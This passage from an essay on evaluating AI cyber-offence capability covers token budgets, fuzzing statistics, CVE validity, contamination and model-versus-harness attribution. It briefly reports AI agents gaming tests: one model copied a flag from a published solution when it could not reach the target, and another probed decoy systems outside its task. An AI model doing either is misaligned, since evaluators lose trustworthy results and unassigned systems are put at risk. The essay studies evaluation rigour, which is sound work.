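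Imperfect checks reduce the benefit of repetition without removing it. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.1, 22 attempts produce about 2.2 successes and 19.8 failures on average. If 30% of the failures look like successes, the attacker has about 8 candidates, of which roughly a quarter are real. That is far better than picking from all 22, and may be good enough for an attacker who can try each candidate with little effort. It may not be good enough for a maintainer who has to investigate every report.

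Feedback also helps during a run. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, further submissions raised models' scores by 25 percentage points when models learned whether each answer was right, and by 9 when they didn't. In the institute's hacking tests, models learned when they had succeeded. Such feedback is realistic for a network takeover, but it would overstate performance in a search for bugs that are hard to confirm.

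### The cost of the next bug

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied the effect of giving a fuzzer more machines. They fuzzed nearly 300 programs for a total of more than four years of processor time. To simulate doubling the number of machines, they halved the time to each discovery. This assumes the machines share everything instantly, so real costs would be higher.

Doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find the same bugs, and 512 machines could reproduce nearly six hours of one machine's discoveries in under a minute. But each additional bug found within a fixed time required multiplying the number of machines.

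The repeated-attempts formula explains both results. If one random input triggers bug *i* with probability *pᵢ*, the expected number of different bugs after *n* inputs is

*D*(*n*) = Σ [1 − (1 − *pᵢ*)*ⁿ*]

After *n* inputs, the fuzzer will almost certainly have found any bug with *pᵢ* far above 1/*n* and missed any with *pᵢ* far below it. Doubling *n* halves this threshold. Suppose there are about as many bugs with probabilities between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 as between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 4,000, and so on. Each doubling of *n* then uncovers about the same number of new bugs, so finding bugs at a steady rate requires exponential growth in the number of machines.

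This pattern is empirical, and some programs departed from it. Returns were even worse for some, such as Wireshark, where 64 machines covered no more code than eight did. On the library libxml2, coverage rose suddenly after a long slow phase, presumably because the fuzzer had got past a difficult check.

The AI Security Institute's results have the same shape as the main finding, with tasks in place of bugs. The same explanation may apply if the difficulty of its tasks varies as widely as the difficulty of triggering bugs. Open-ended searches are a better comparison, and there the AI data are mixed. Kim and colleagues counted how many new bugs each model found in successive blocks of 1 million output tokens per target:

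| Model | First million | Second | Third | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 51 | 22 | 43 | $4,318 |
| Grok 4.7 | 18 | 6 | 1 | $4,120 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10 | 7 | 2 | $208 |

Under the logarithmic rule, the third million tokens should produce about 58% (log₂ 1.5) as many bugs as the second. Grok and DeepSeek fell below this, but their numbers are so small that chance could explain the shortfall. Sol found almost twice as many bugs in the third million as in the second, which the rule can't explain.

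A fuzzer gets little information from its failed attempts, but a model can recognize a mistake that programmers have repeated and look for more instances of it. This may be why Sol found bugs faster late in its searches. Of its 116 bugs, 99 were in three components that read disk images, where similar code might well contain similar mistakes. But Kim and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they stopped their repeat runs with Sol at 2 million tokens, so the evidence for the late speed-up comes from a single search of each target.

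*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022), a theoretical paper, offers a useful way to describe these differences. It models a search with two numbers, the initial rate of discovery and how much harder each bug is to find than the last. Making a searcher ten times faster changes only the initial rate. For a more creative searcher, the difficulty grows more slowly, so in the paper's model it eventually finds more bugs even if it starts out slower. Extra machines or tokens work like added speed. A better AI model may add both speed and creativity, which fits the results for Sol and Grok, since they cost about the same but only Sol kept finding bugs.

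### Which budget to make equal

A comparison with "equal budgets" still has to specify equal amounts of what. Each unit favours a different kind of system:

| Held equal | Tends to favour |
|---|---|
| Output tokens | Expensive models, and models that write little before each experiment |
| Total tokens | Harnesses that keep the context short |
| Money | Cheap models |
| Wall-clock time | Models that respond quickly, and harnesses that run many agents at once |
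| Tool calls | Models that think for a long time before each action |
| Attempts | Systems that spend a lot on each attempt |

Kim and colleagues limited output tokens because these measure the model's own work. Time depends on the speed of the provider's servers, and the cost of input tokens depends on how much earlier text the provider has stored for reuse. The reasons are sensible, but the choice affects the ranking. With the same number of output tokens, Grok found 25 bugs and DeepSeek found 19, but Grok cost about twenty times as much. Limited to the $208 spent on DeepSeek, Grok would have had only about 5% of the tokens it used, and would almost certainly have found fewer than 19 bugs. We can't scale up DeepSeek's result to Grok's $4,120, because DeepSeek was already finding very little by the end.

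The unit used to set the budget matters even between two expensive models. Sol used about 2,700 output tokens per experiment on the target machine and Claude Opus 5 used 6,500, so the same limit on output tokens let Sol run 2.4 times as many experiments.

A limit on tool calls would have the opposite bias. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran models three times on each of 39 Cybench puzzles, using the same harness. GPT-5.5 averaged 21 tool calls per attempt and solved 94%. The much cheaper DeepSeek v4 Flash averaged 145 and solved 86%, with some successes coming after more than 800 calls. With a limit of 50 calls, DeepSeek would have looked far weaker. Their costs per solved puzzle were close, at $1.16 for GPT-5.5 and $1.45 for DeepSeek.

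Systems given equal time can spend different amounts, as in the alias2-mini experiment, where Claude Code cost three times as much as Codex. A time limit still suits some questions, such as whether an attack can finish before defenders notice it.

Money is the most natural unit for attackers and buyers, but results in dollars go out of date as token prices fall. If the price falls to a tenth, the same budget buys ten times as many tokens, or log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 more doublings. Under the logarithmic rule, the same model's score at that budget would rise by 3.3*β*. Readers can recalculate the cost later if testers publish token counts as well as dollars.

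Irregular recommends measuring cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. It is high when runs are too short to succeed, falls as they get longer, and rises again when they continue after the model is hopelessly stuck. The run length with the lowest cost per success is the point at which to give up and start again. But refusals can distort this measure. In Kassianik and colleagues' main comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 9% of the puzzles but had the lowest cost per solved puzzle, at $0.42, because it refused in 106 of 117 attempts and a refusal costs almost nothing. In later runs, after OpenAI had verified the testers' account, it solved 87%.

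No single unit is neutral, so testers should record tokens, money, time and tool calls for every run and plot success against each of them. One long run also provides the results for every shorter limit. Kassianik and colleagues used this to work out what each model would have solved with $0.80 per attempt instead of $2.10. The method needs no extra runs and compares each model with itself, though a model told it had only $0.80 might have worked differently.

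### What a modest budget buys

Attackers can afford these larger budgets without a laboratory's resources. At the 50-million-token limit, the AI Security Institute's runs cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, 22 attempts would cost about $220 and give a 90% chance of at least one success. The tenfold increase in token budget on the institute's ranges improved results by up to 59% and required no particular technical skill from the person running the model, whereas building a custom harness usually takes expertise.

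The replay by Kassianik and colleagues shows how much a few dollars can add to a fixed model and harness:

| Model | Solved with $0.80 per attempt | Solved with the full budget |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% |

GPT-5.5 solved nearly everything it could for less than $0.80, while Opus 4.8 still had much to gain from a larger budget. The extra money also let DeepSeek close about two thirds of the gap to GPT-5.5's score at the lower limit. On short puzzles, a little more money can therefore make up for much of the difference between a weaker model and a better one.

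The search for unknown Windows bugs gave a different result. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash cost only $11 per bug, so an attacker who needs just one might choose it. But it found 19 bugs with its full budget, while GPT-6 Sol found 51 in its first million tokens per target. Raising DeepSeek's tokens from 1 to 3 million added only nine bugs. Kim and colleagues did not try many fresh DeepSeek searches on the same targets, which would have cost little and shown whether repetition could find the bugs that longer runs missed.

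## What counts as a success, and when a difference is real

Any gap between two systems is a difference in the number of crashes, bugs, flags or completed steps counted for each. Some of these may be duplicates, and others may not be successes. Even if both counts are correct, the difference may be due to chance.

### From crashes to bugs

Many different inputs can trigger the same bug. For example, if a program copies text into memory without checking its length, any text that is too long may crash it. Researchers therefore try to remove duplicates before reporting a count, usually with an automatic rule. The fuzzer AFL counts a crash as unique if the input reached an edge (a jump from one block of code to another) that no earlier crashing input had reached, or missed an edge that all the earlier ones had reached. So two inputs that reach the same faulty line by different routes can count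 as two unique crashes.

Klees and colleagues checked this rule on cxxfilt, where AFL and AFLFast had produced 57,142 "unique" crashing inputs. The program's developers had since fixed most of the bugs, so the researchers built 812 versions from its later history and ran every input on each. If a code change stopped an input from crashing the program, they assigned the input to the bug that the change had fixed. They also inspected these changes by hand and split one that had fixed several bugs. Nine fixes accounted for all but about a hundred of the inputs, an average of more than 6,000 inputs per bug.

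Most of AFLFast's lead disappeared when bugs were counted instead of crashes. If the two fuzzers were equally good, the probability of a gap in crashes at least as large as the one observed would be about 10⁻¹⁰. For the gap in bugs, the probability was 6.6%, above the usual 5% limit for statistical significance. One bug accounted for 31,103 of the crashing inputs and another for only two, so a fuzzer can collect thousands of extra crashes without finding a new bug.

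Another common rule groups crashes by the functions running when the program failed. It produced 595 groups for the nine bugs, which is much closer to the true count, but about 16% of the groups mixed crashes from different bugs. One bug had no group of its own, so a count based on this rule would have missed it.

Overcounting can reverse a comparison. MemLock's evaluation relied on unique crashes, and MemLock produced many more of them than AFL. But when Schloegel and colleagues traced the crashes in three programs to their causes, AFL had found four bugs and MemLock three. MemLock favours inputs that make function calls nest deeply, so a single bug may produce many crashes that look different.

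AI searches can count the same bug more than once too. Carlini and colleagues ran models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into about a thousand open-source repositories and graded the worst crash on a scale from 1 to 5. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in the two lowest grades, against roughly 250 to 275 each for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. With about seven entry points per repository, some of these crashes may come from the same bug. The count at the top grade, full control of the program, is harder to inflate. Mythos Preview reached that grade on ten separate targets, and neither older model got beyond a single crash at grade 3.

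### What "500 vulnerabilities" would need

Suppose a company announces that its model has found 500 vulnerabilities. To judge the claim, a reader needs to know how many are distinct, how serious they are, who checked them, and how many the software's maintainers accepted.

Researchers often answer with a number of CVEs, the public identifiers for vulnerabilities. Schloegel and colleagues looked up 339 CVEs that 35 fuzzing papers had claimed:

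| Status | Share |
|---|---|
| Valid, and fixed or at least acknowledged | 43% |
| Reserved, with details still hidden | 26% |
| Ignored by the maintainers | 20% |
| Invalid, including duplicates | 11% |

Some of the reserved CVEs may turn out to be valid, so 43% is the minimum valid share. Of the 251 CVEs whose details were public, 145 (58%) were valid. Eighteen of the 35 papers claimed only CVEs that developers had fixed. But the paper on a fuzzer called SoFi claimed seven vulnerabilities in modern browser engines, and the browsers' developers had rejected all seven, six before the paper's submission deadline. Six of MemLock's CVEs referred to a single bug, which the maintainers never acknowledged.

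Six CVEs can refer to a single bug, but CVE counts can also understate the number of bugs. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes the 271 bugs that the model identified and Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Mozilla groups the bugs it finds itself, and for this release it put them into three CVEs, covering 154, 55 and 107 bugs. These add up to 316 because they include bugs found by other means.

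Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. A high rating means that normal use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the bug. Engineers assign the rating based on symptoms, such as a memory error reported by Address Sanitizer, and generally don't build an exploit to confirm it. One such bug usually isn't enough to compromise Firefox, because an attacker must also escape the sandbox that isolates web content from the rest of the computer. The 180 bugs needed urgent fixes, but we can't count them as 180 working attacks.

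A real bug is not necessarily a vulnerability. Carlini and colleagues report that all 112 Firefox bugs they sent to Mozilla from an Opus 4.6 search were true positives. PPC Land's *The Firefox security harness that fixed 271 bugs no one had found* counts 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of them high-severity, apparently from the same search.

Carlini and colleagues hired security contractors to check the severity ratings from Mythos Preview's wider search. The contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports and were within one level in 98%. This is good evidence about those 198, but the team sends its most severe findings for review first, so agreement might be lower among the thousands still waiting. Maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities at that point, but this mostly reflects how long disclosure takes and is weak evidence of how many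 they would accept.

Acceptance also depends on how thoroughly others have searched the code. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, and produced four false positives. The project had reportedly already used several AI scanners.

A rise in accepted vulnerabilities doesn't show what caused it. Epoch AI, a research group, counted high- and critical-severity CVEs at 21 organisations and found them 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The rise coincided with both the release of Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in credits for using it. Older models might have found many of the same bugs with that much spending. Similarly, roughly 37 of the bugs Mozilla fixed in April came from the same pipeline running other models,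 but that number can't be compared with the 271 unless each model's budget is known.

### Measuring with one competitor's ruler

The program used to measure results can bias a comparison. Schloegel and colleagues repeated a measurement on cxxfilt that compared two fuzzers, FishFuzz (published in 2023) and AFL++. FishFuzz appeared to reach 8.44% more edges than AFL++ when they used the FishFuzz team's measuring program, but only 1.69% more when they used a neutral one.

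AddressSanitizer adds checking code to the program under test. FishFuzz was the only fuzzer in the comparison that tracked coverage inside this code, so it kept inputs that reached new parts of it, while the others discarded them. The FishFuzz paper then scored every fuzzer with a program that counted those parts. This could easily have been an accident, but it produced four fifths of FishFuzz's measured advantage.

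AI tests carry the same risk when a language model grades them, since it might favour attempts by models from its own family. Ordinary grading code can be wrong too. Anthropic corrected some of its earlier Cybench results after finding that the grader had marked successful submissions as failures.

Unclear rules can also affect scores. CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 known vulnerabilities, gives a model a description of a bug and asks for an input that triggers it. An input counts only if it crashes the vulnerable version and not the patched one. Anthropic reports scores of 83% for Mythos Preview and 67% for Opus 4.6. Epoch AI suspects that the best models have little left to gain on this test. They crash the software more than 95% of the time when any crash counts, and the prompt doesn't make clear that they must use the described bug, so part of the gap to 100% may reflect a misunderstanding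 of the task.

Some tasks may have no solution. ExploitGym's designers told Epoch AI that only 60% to 70% of its 898 vulnerabilities probably allow the required code execution. If the true share is 65%, Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 27% of the solvable tasks, compared with 17% of all tasks.

### How the agent got the flag

A captured flag is easy to score because the string is either right or wrong, but an agent can obtain the right string without carrying out the attack. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, ran six models on 240 puzzles from four benchmarks and traced how each flag first appeared in the logs.

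Their method splits a log into individual actions and the responses to them. Two language models from different companies then label the actions and identify the first one that exploits the target. If the target then returns the flag, the log supports the success. If the flag appears only in the agent's own reasoning, a person decides whether the agent worked it out, remembered it or guessed. Security researchers rechecked 92 cases without seeing the labels. They agreed with 93.5% of the labels for genuine solutions and 86.7% of those for cases without a demonstrated exploit, so the results are approximate.

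| How the agent obtained the flag | Share of 1,056 flags |
|---|---|
| By an attack it carried out | 72.9% |
| By reasoning that a person verified | 10.9% |
| Without evidence of either | 16.2% |

In 151 of the unsupported cases, the flag was exposed, for example in a file the agent could read without an attack. Only 17 involved recall or an outside source. In one of those, Claude Opus 4.8 could not connect to the target of a Cybench puzzle, so it found the flag in the organisers' published solution, whereas an agent that reported the broken connection would have scored zero.

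Counting only flags obtained through attacks lowered every model's success rate by 17 to 23 percentage points and changed the order of the models (the two rankings had a correlation of 0.60, where 1 means identical). The losses were similar for all six models, which suggests that the order changed because their original scores were close. The rule is too strict for puzzles that an agent can legitimately solve by reasoning. The unsupported share varied much more between benchmarks than between models, from 8.6% on the small collection CTFTiny to 31.0% on Cybench, so this check matters more for Cybench scores than for most.

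Milner and colleagues tried to detect shortcuts from keywords in the command that revealed the flag, but their detector raised an alarm for 29.0% of the unsupported cases and 28.2% of the genuine attacks. The same command can be legitimate analysis in one log and a shortcut in another, so someone has to read the steps before it.

Some agents look for shortcuts outside the assigned task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test built from ExploitGym's hardest tasks, with decoy targets in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests. GPT-6 Astra never tried to reach them and still solved some of the tasks legitimately.

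### Contamination and the perfect score

Even when a log shows a real attack, the model may have learned it from a published solution. A test is contaminated when its answers, or material close to them, were in the model's training data. Tests that use known vulnerabilities are especially at risk because patches, bug reports and sometimes working exploits become public after disclosure.

ExploitBench contains 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine inside Chrome. It gives the model a description of each one and awards up to 16 points for successive kinds of control over the program. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score. OpenAI was concerned about contamination, so it built a second test from 20 newer high-severity V8 vulnerabilities that became public between June and August 2026. Astra gained code execution on these far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer output tokens.

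Testing on newer exploits was the right response to the problem, because if Astra had merely memorised the older ones, its advantage should have shrunk. How well the new test rules out memorisation depends on when Astra's training data ended, which OpenAI's post doesn't state. The strongest evidence against memorisation is that, during the test, Astra discovered two zero-days, which it can't have memorised, and used them in an exploit chain.

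A model that finds one zero-day affecting several versions of V8 could use it to solve several tasks, so one discovery would count as several successes. ExploitGym guards against this by checking that the exploit uses the intended bug.

A fresh test is also small. Even if a model solved all 20 new vulnerabilities, its true success rate on similar ones could plausibly be as low as 83%. If it solved 10, the rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%.

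Comparing old puzzles with new ones is another way to estimate contamination, though the new ones may be harder. Milner and colleagues cite a study in which agents solved 14.4% of a reused set of puzzles but only 6.3% of those in live competitions. Web access can have a similar effect to contamination. In the same study, web access raised one agent's score from about 13% to 24%, and several of the flags the agent submitted came from public solutions.

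Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index leaves it unclear whether the models could have seen the answer. The report calls the real flaw in its vulnerability test "previously unseen", yet a chart labels the same test "Real-CVE". Perhaps the flaw received a CVE only after the test, but the report doesn't give a date. Booz Allen also says models of every kind scored near the ceiling on the planted flaw, but eight of the 18 have a vulnerability score of zero. This mismatch and the conflicting statements about whether any frontier model identified the real flaw make it impossible to tell what a model had to do to earn points.

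### Two bugs behind 181 successes

In one test on Firefox, Mythos Preview's rate of full success fell from 72.4% to 4.4% when Anthropic removed two bugs. Anthropic reported this in the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its own tests of a new model.

Anthropic started with 50 categories of crash that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147. It placed each model in a container with those crashes and Firefox's JavaScript engine, but without the browser's sandbox and other outer defences. To succeed fully, the model had to write an exploit that copied a secret to another directory. A controlled crash earned half credit. There were five attempts per category, 250 in total. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview succeeded fully 181 times and partially 29 times.

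Almost every success used the same two bugs, whichever category the attempt began with, because the model could look through all the crashes and pick the most promising. Anthropic then repeated the test without those two. *Section 3* and *Firefox 147*, two pages of an outside transcription of the system card, give the rates from its charts:

| Model | Full success, all bugs | Any success, all bugs | Any success, two bugs removed |
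|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 72.4% | 84.0% | 85.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.8% | 15.2% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 0% | 4.4% | 12.0% |

If the 250 attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview's full-success rate would run from about 67% to 78%. That is a reasonable range for how often the model would succeed on the same crashes again. It doesn't apply to a new set of Firefox bugs, because nearly all the successes depend on two bugs that happened to be in this set.

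When attempts come in groups with similar outcomes, statisticians estimate how many independent attempts they are worth:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of attempts, *k* is the number in each group, and *ρ* measures how alike the outcomes within a group are, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (identical). With groups of five, 250 attempts carry as much information as about 83 independent ones if *ρ* is 0.5, and only 50 if it is 1. Even 50 is too high here, because attempts from different categories used the same bugs. Anthropic also reports how many distinct bugs each model used to achieve code execution, which is more useful. Mythos Preview used four and Opus 4.6 used one.

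The 4.4% figure is an equally poor measure of Mythos Preview's true ability, because choosing the most exploitable bug is part of an attacker's work, and one good bug may be enough. Without the top two bugs, the model still got at least a controlled crash as often as before, but it usually couldn't turn the remaining bugs into full code execution.

Removing two bugs also changed the order of the older models. Opus 4.6 led Sonnet 4.6 on the full set but trailed it when those two bugs were removed. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suggested that Sonnet recognised the two best bugs but couldn't exploit them, and did better when it had to explore others. The gap without those bugs, 12.0% to 7.6%, may be due to chance. Even with 250 independent attempts per model, a gap this large would arise about one time in ten between equally good models.

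### Ruling out luck

A single run can give the wrong winner, as the comparison of AFL and AFLFast on nm showed. Yet of the 150 fuzzing papers that Schloegel and colleagues audited, 63% used no statistical test and 73% gave no measure of uncertainty, such as an interval or a standard deviation.

Fuzzing researchers usually use the Mann–Whitney test, which considers only the order of the results. Suppose fuzzers A and B each run three times, and someone sorts the six results from lowest to highest. There are 20 ways to choose which three positions belong to A, and if the fuzzers are equally good, all 20 are equally likely. The most extreme outcomes are the two in which one fuzzer takes all three top places. A two-sided test, which allows for either fuzzer being better, therefore can't give a probability below

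2/20 = 10%

With three runs on each side, the test can never reach the 5% limit, however large the gap. Schloegel and colleagues give the example of one fuzzer scoring 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002 while another scores 1,205, 1,207 and 1,208, an obvious difference that the test can't confirm. The minimum p-value is 2/70, or about 3%, with four runs each and 2/252, or 0.8%, with five. Of the audited papers, 15% used this test with five or fewer runs, which is so few that failing to find a difference means very little.

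AI tests often record only success or failure, which gives less information per attempt than a graded score would. The median in Happe and Cito's review is five attempts. If two equally good models make five attempts each and succeed five times in total, those successes will split 4 to 1 or more unevenly, in either model's favor, about 21% of the time.

The same calculation applies to the two versions of Mythos Preview that the AI Security Institute ran on "The Last Ones", where the earlier one succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6. A standard 95% interval for a success rate *p* measured over *n* attempts is

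[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

When one version succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts and another in 6 of 10, the 95% confidence intervals for their success rates run from 11% to 60% and from 31% to 83%. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two rates are equal, so it is better to test the difference directly. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear about 37% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 30% and 60% would require about 40 attempts with each version.

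Ten attempts at the 32-step range provide fewer than 320 independent observations, because an agent that gets stuck on one step never tries the later ones. A second range, "Cooling Tower", provides better evidence. According to Epoch AI, the newer version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, while every other model had failed all ten. If the two versions were equally good, a gap this large across both ranges would occur only about 7% of the time. The newer version is probably better, but the evidence is still thin.

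### Tasks vary as well as runs

A model's score depends on which tasks the testers chose, as the Firefox test showed. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute accounts for this with a hierarchical bootstrap. It draws a new set of tasks at random from the original set, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws runs for each task in the same way and recalculates the result. It repeats this 1,000 times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. To compare two models, testers can draw the same tasks for both and calculate the difference each time.

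Klees and colleagues named bootstrap methods as an alternative to the Mann–Whitney test, but none of the 150 later papers used one. A bootstrap can't make up for a lack of variation in the results. If a model succeeds in every run of every task, each redrawn set also gives 100%, and the bootstrap gives an uncertainty of zero. The institute's suite comes close to this with its longest tasks. Only six would take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the results can't show how long a task would have to be before the model began to fail.

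### How large, and how many comparisons

With enough runs, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Testers should therefore also report the effect size, which measures how large the difference is. For fuzzers, a common choice is the share of all possible pairs of runs in which A beats B:

*Â* = (pairs A wins + ½ × ties) / (runs of A × runs of B)

One measure of effect size is the probability that a random run of A would beat a random run of B. A value of 0.5 means that neither is better, and 0.9 means that A would win nine times in ten. In the audit, 88% of papers gave no effect size. For success rates, the difference between them is easier to understand. On "The Last Ones" the difference was 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −12 to +60, so the newer version could be slightly worse or much better.

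Every extra comparison is another chance for luck to produce a winner. If there are *m* independent comparisons and no real differences, the probability of at least one false finding at the 5% limit is

1 − 0.95*ᵐ*

If two fuzzers performed equally well, 18 independent tests at the 5% level would still have a 60% chance of producing at least one significant difference. When Schloegel and colleagues reran DARWIN on 18 programs, it came first on nine, and its lead was statistically significant on four. Chance alone would be expected to produce about one significant result, so DARWIN probably does have an advantage on some programs. But its original paper reported only 1.73% more coverage than AFL, which may be too little to matter to anyone choosing a fuzzer.

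The simplest correction divides the 5% limit by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.28% for 18. The number of comparisons grows quickly in a ranking. Eighteen models form 153 pairs, and if all the models were equally good, testing each pair at 5% would still produce about eight apparent differences. Testers can avoid most of this problem by naming the comparison they care about and the measure of success before the first run.

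## An experiment that separates the contributions

The prize-winning fuzzer DARWIN gives each kind of mutation a weight and uses an evolutionary algorithm to adapt the weights to the program under test. Its paper reported that DARWIN had the highest median coverage on 15 of 19 programs, but in the rerun for *SoK* it had a clear lead on only four.

DARWIN differs from AFL in several ways besides its use of evolution, including that it changes the weights during a run at all, so even a large lead over AFL wouldn't show that evolution was responsible. Schloegel and colleagues isolated the algorithm by comparing DARWIN with a version that draws new weights at random at regular intervals and is otherwise the same. They found no significant difference between the two. Evolution may still have a small effect, but this result leaves no reason to credit it with DARWIN's lead.

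Fuzzers that use neural networks have led to a longer dispute. *NEUZZ* (2018) presented a fuzzer that trains a network to predict which branches of a program an input will reach. The program's behaviour changes abruptly from one input to the next, but the network's predictions change smoothly, so the fuzzer can calculate which changes to an input are most likely to reach new code. Nicolae, Eisele and Zeller (2023), in *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing*, tested fuzzers of this kind using more than 11 years of processor time and 5.5 years of GPU time, and could not reproduce the original performance claims. Even after they improved the neural approach, ordinary gray-box fuzzers beat it almost every time.

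NEUZZ's developers replied in *When Revisiting is Wrong!* (She, Pei and colleagues, 2024) that the re-evaluation had bugs, including an initialisation error and mistakes in how it collected the training data and the results. They report that, with these fixed, NEUZZ beat AFL on four programs, with five runs on each. The sample is small and the developers have a stake in the result, although anyone can check the bugs they list in the code. Beating AFL also wouldn't show how much the neural network contributed. Measuring that would require comparing NEUZZ with a copy that chooses its mutations at random, as Schloegel and colleagues did for DARWIN.

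A faulty copy of a system can make its rival look better than it is. This may have happened in the DARWIN paper, where an existing fuzzer, MOpt, did very badly. MOpt did much better in a rerun by Schloegel and colleagues, who suspect that the DARWIN team's version had too few mutations available. Before comparing systems, testers should check that each one can reproduce a result its developers published.

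### What to replace in an AI test

To test one component of a harness, a tester can keep the component's place in the harness and remove its judgement, much as the random weights did in DARWIN:

| Component | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Ranking of files by promise | Random order |
| Planner that writes tasks for other agents | The same number of tasks, with files and attack types drawn at random |
| Sub-agents that share findings | The same number of independent runs |
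| Summaries of earlier steps | The most recent text, cut to the same length |
| Checker that rejects false findings | Random rejection of the same share of findings |

This is better than deleting the component. Deleting a planner frees tokens for the other agents, so the score would reflect both the loss of the planner and their larger token budget.

A tester can replace the whole harness with a general-purpose one, or the model with an older model. An older model is a better baseline than a generator of random text, which would almost never produce a working command. The generator would score zero, so the real model would get credit for everything. If the harness offers a fixed menu of actions, the tester can also write a script that picks from the menu at random. Success on a task that the script regularly solves is weak evidence of the model's ability, because the harness and tools can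 solve that task without a model.

### A two-by-two example

The smallest experiment that can separate a model from a harness has two of each. These scores are invented:

| | Bare command loop | Custom harness |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 10% | 70% |
| Strong model | 80% | 90% |

The harness is worth 60 points to the weak model and 10 to the strong one. Switching to the strong model is worth 70 points in the bare loop and 20 in the custom harness. The interaction is the difference between the harness's two effects:

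(90 − 80) − (70 − 10) = −50

It is negative because the strong model can already do much of what the harness helps the weak model do.

All four scores are necessary. Without the 90%, for example, nobody could calculate the interaction. Published results rarely include all four, and Booz Allen's Cyber Weapon Index includes almost none of the scores measured with a harness.

Changing both parts raises the score from 10% to 90%, a gain of 80 points. How much of that is due to the model? If the tester changes the model first, the model gets 70 points and the harness 10. If the tester changes the harness first, the harness gets 60 and the model 20. The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a coalition, averages over the possible orders:

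Model: (70 + 20) / 2 = 45

Harness: (60 + 10) / 2 = 35

This is the same as crediting each part with its effect when added alone and then splitting the interaction equally, since 70 − 25 = 45 and 60 − 25 = 35.

The Shapley value is attractive because the shares add up to the total gain, a part that never changes the score gets nothing, and two parts with identical effects get equal shares. But the equal split of the interaction is a convention, and no experiment could show that 25 of the overlapping points belong to the model.

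The shares also depend on how many parts the tester counts. Suppose the custom harness consists of a memory and a planner, and neither has any effect without the other. If the tester counts them as two parts, there are six possible orders instead of two. The model's average share then rises from 45 points to 53.3, and the memory and planner get 13.3 each, even though every score in the table stays the same.

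For most decisions, one of the original differences is more useful than the average. An attacker who has only the weak model wants to know that the harness adds 60 points. The strong model's developer needs to know that users could add 10 points with a custom harness. A defender whose opponents already have the harness should prepare for them to gain 20 points from the strong model.

### How the ceiling affects the interaction

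At least 40 points of the −50 interaction are inevitable, because no score can exceed 100%. If the harness had added 60 points to both models, the strong model would have scored 140%, which is 40 points above the maximum.

Statisticians often avoid this problem by using the *log-odds* of success:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 80% corresponds to odds of 4 and 90% to odds of 9. Log-odds have no upper limit. Equal steps in log-odds multiply the odds by the same factor, but each step adds fewer percentage points as the chance of success approaches 100%.

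In the example, the harness multiplies the weak model's odds by 21 and the strong model's by 2.25, so the interaction remains but looks much smaller. Without an interaction, the harness would have multiplied both models' odds by 21, and the strong model would have scored 98.8%, about 9 points above its actual 90%.

Changing the scale can also reverse the conclusion. Suppose another harness raises the weak model from 10% to 30% and the strong one from 80% to 95%. The weak model gains more in percentage points (20 versus 15), but the strong model's odds increase more (by a factor of 4.75 versus 3.9).

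The claim that weak models benefit most from a harness should therefore hold on both scales. It does for the software scores in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's odds of success were 2.3 times as high with its best harness as with its worst, while Claude Opus 4.5's odds barely changed between a simple harness and an elaborate one.

Percentage points are better for predicting how many attacks will succeed, while log-odds are better for testing whether two parts do the same work. Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%, so if one model always passes a test, switching to log-odds won't help and the tester needs harder tasks.

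### More models, harnesses and budgets

With only two models and two harnesses, one unusual model or harness might skew the result, so a larger crossed experiment like David and Gervais's is safer. A useful set of harnesses would include a bare command loop, a general-purpose harness, a custom harness and, ideally, the one each model's developer recommends.

Budgets add little to the cost, since one long run also covers every shorter limit. For a single budget, the tester can then fit this equation to the results:

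ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *μ* + *aₘ* + *cₕ* + *gₘₕ* + *uⱼ* + *vₘₕⱼ*

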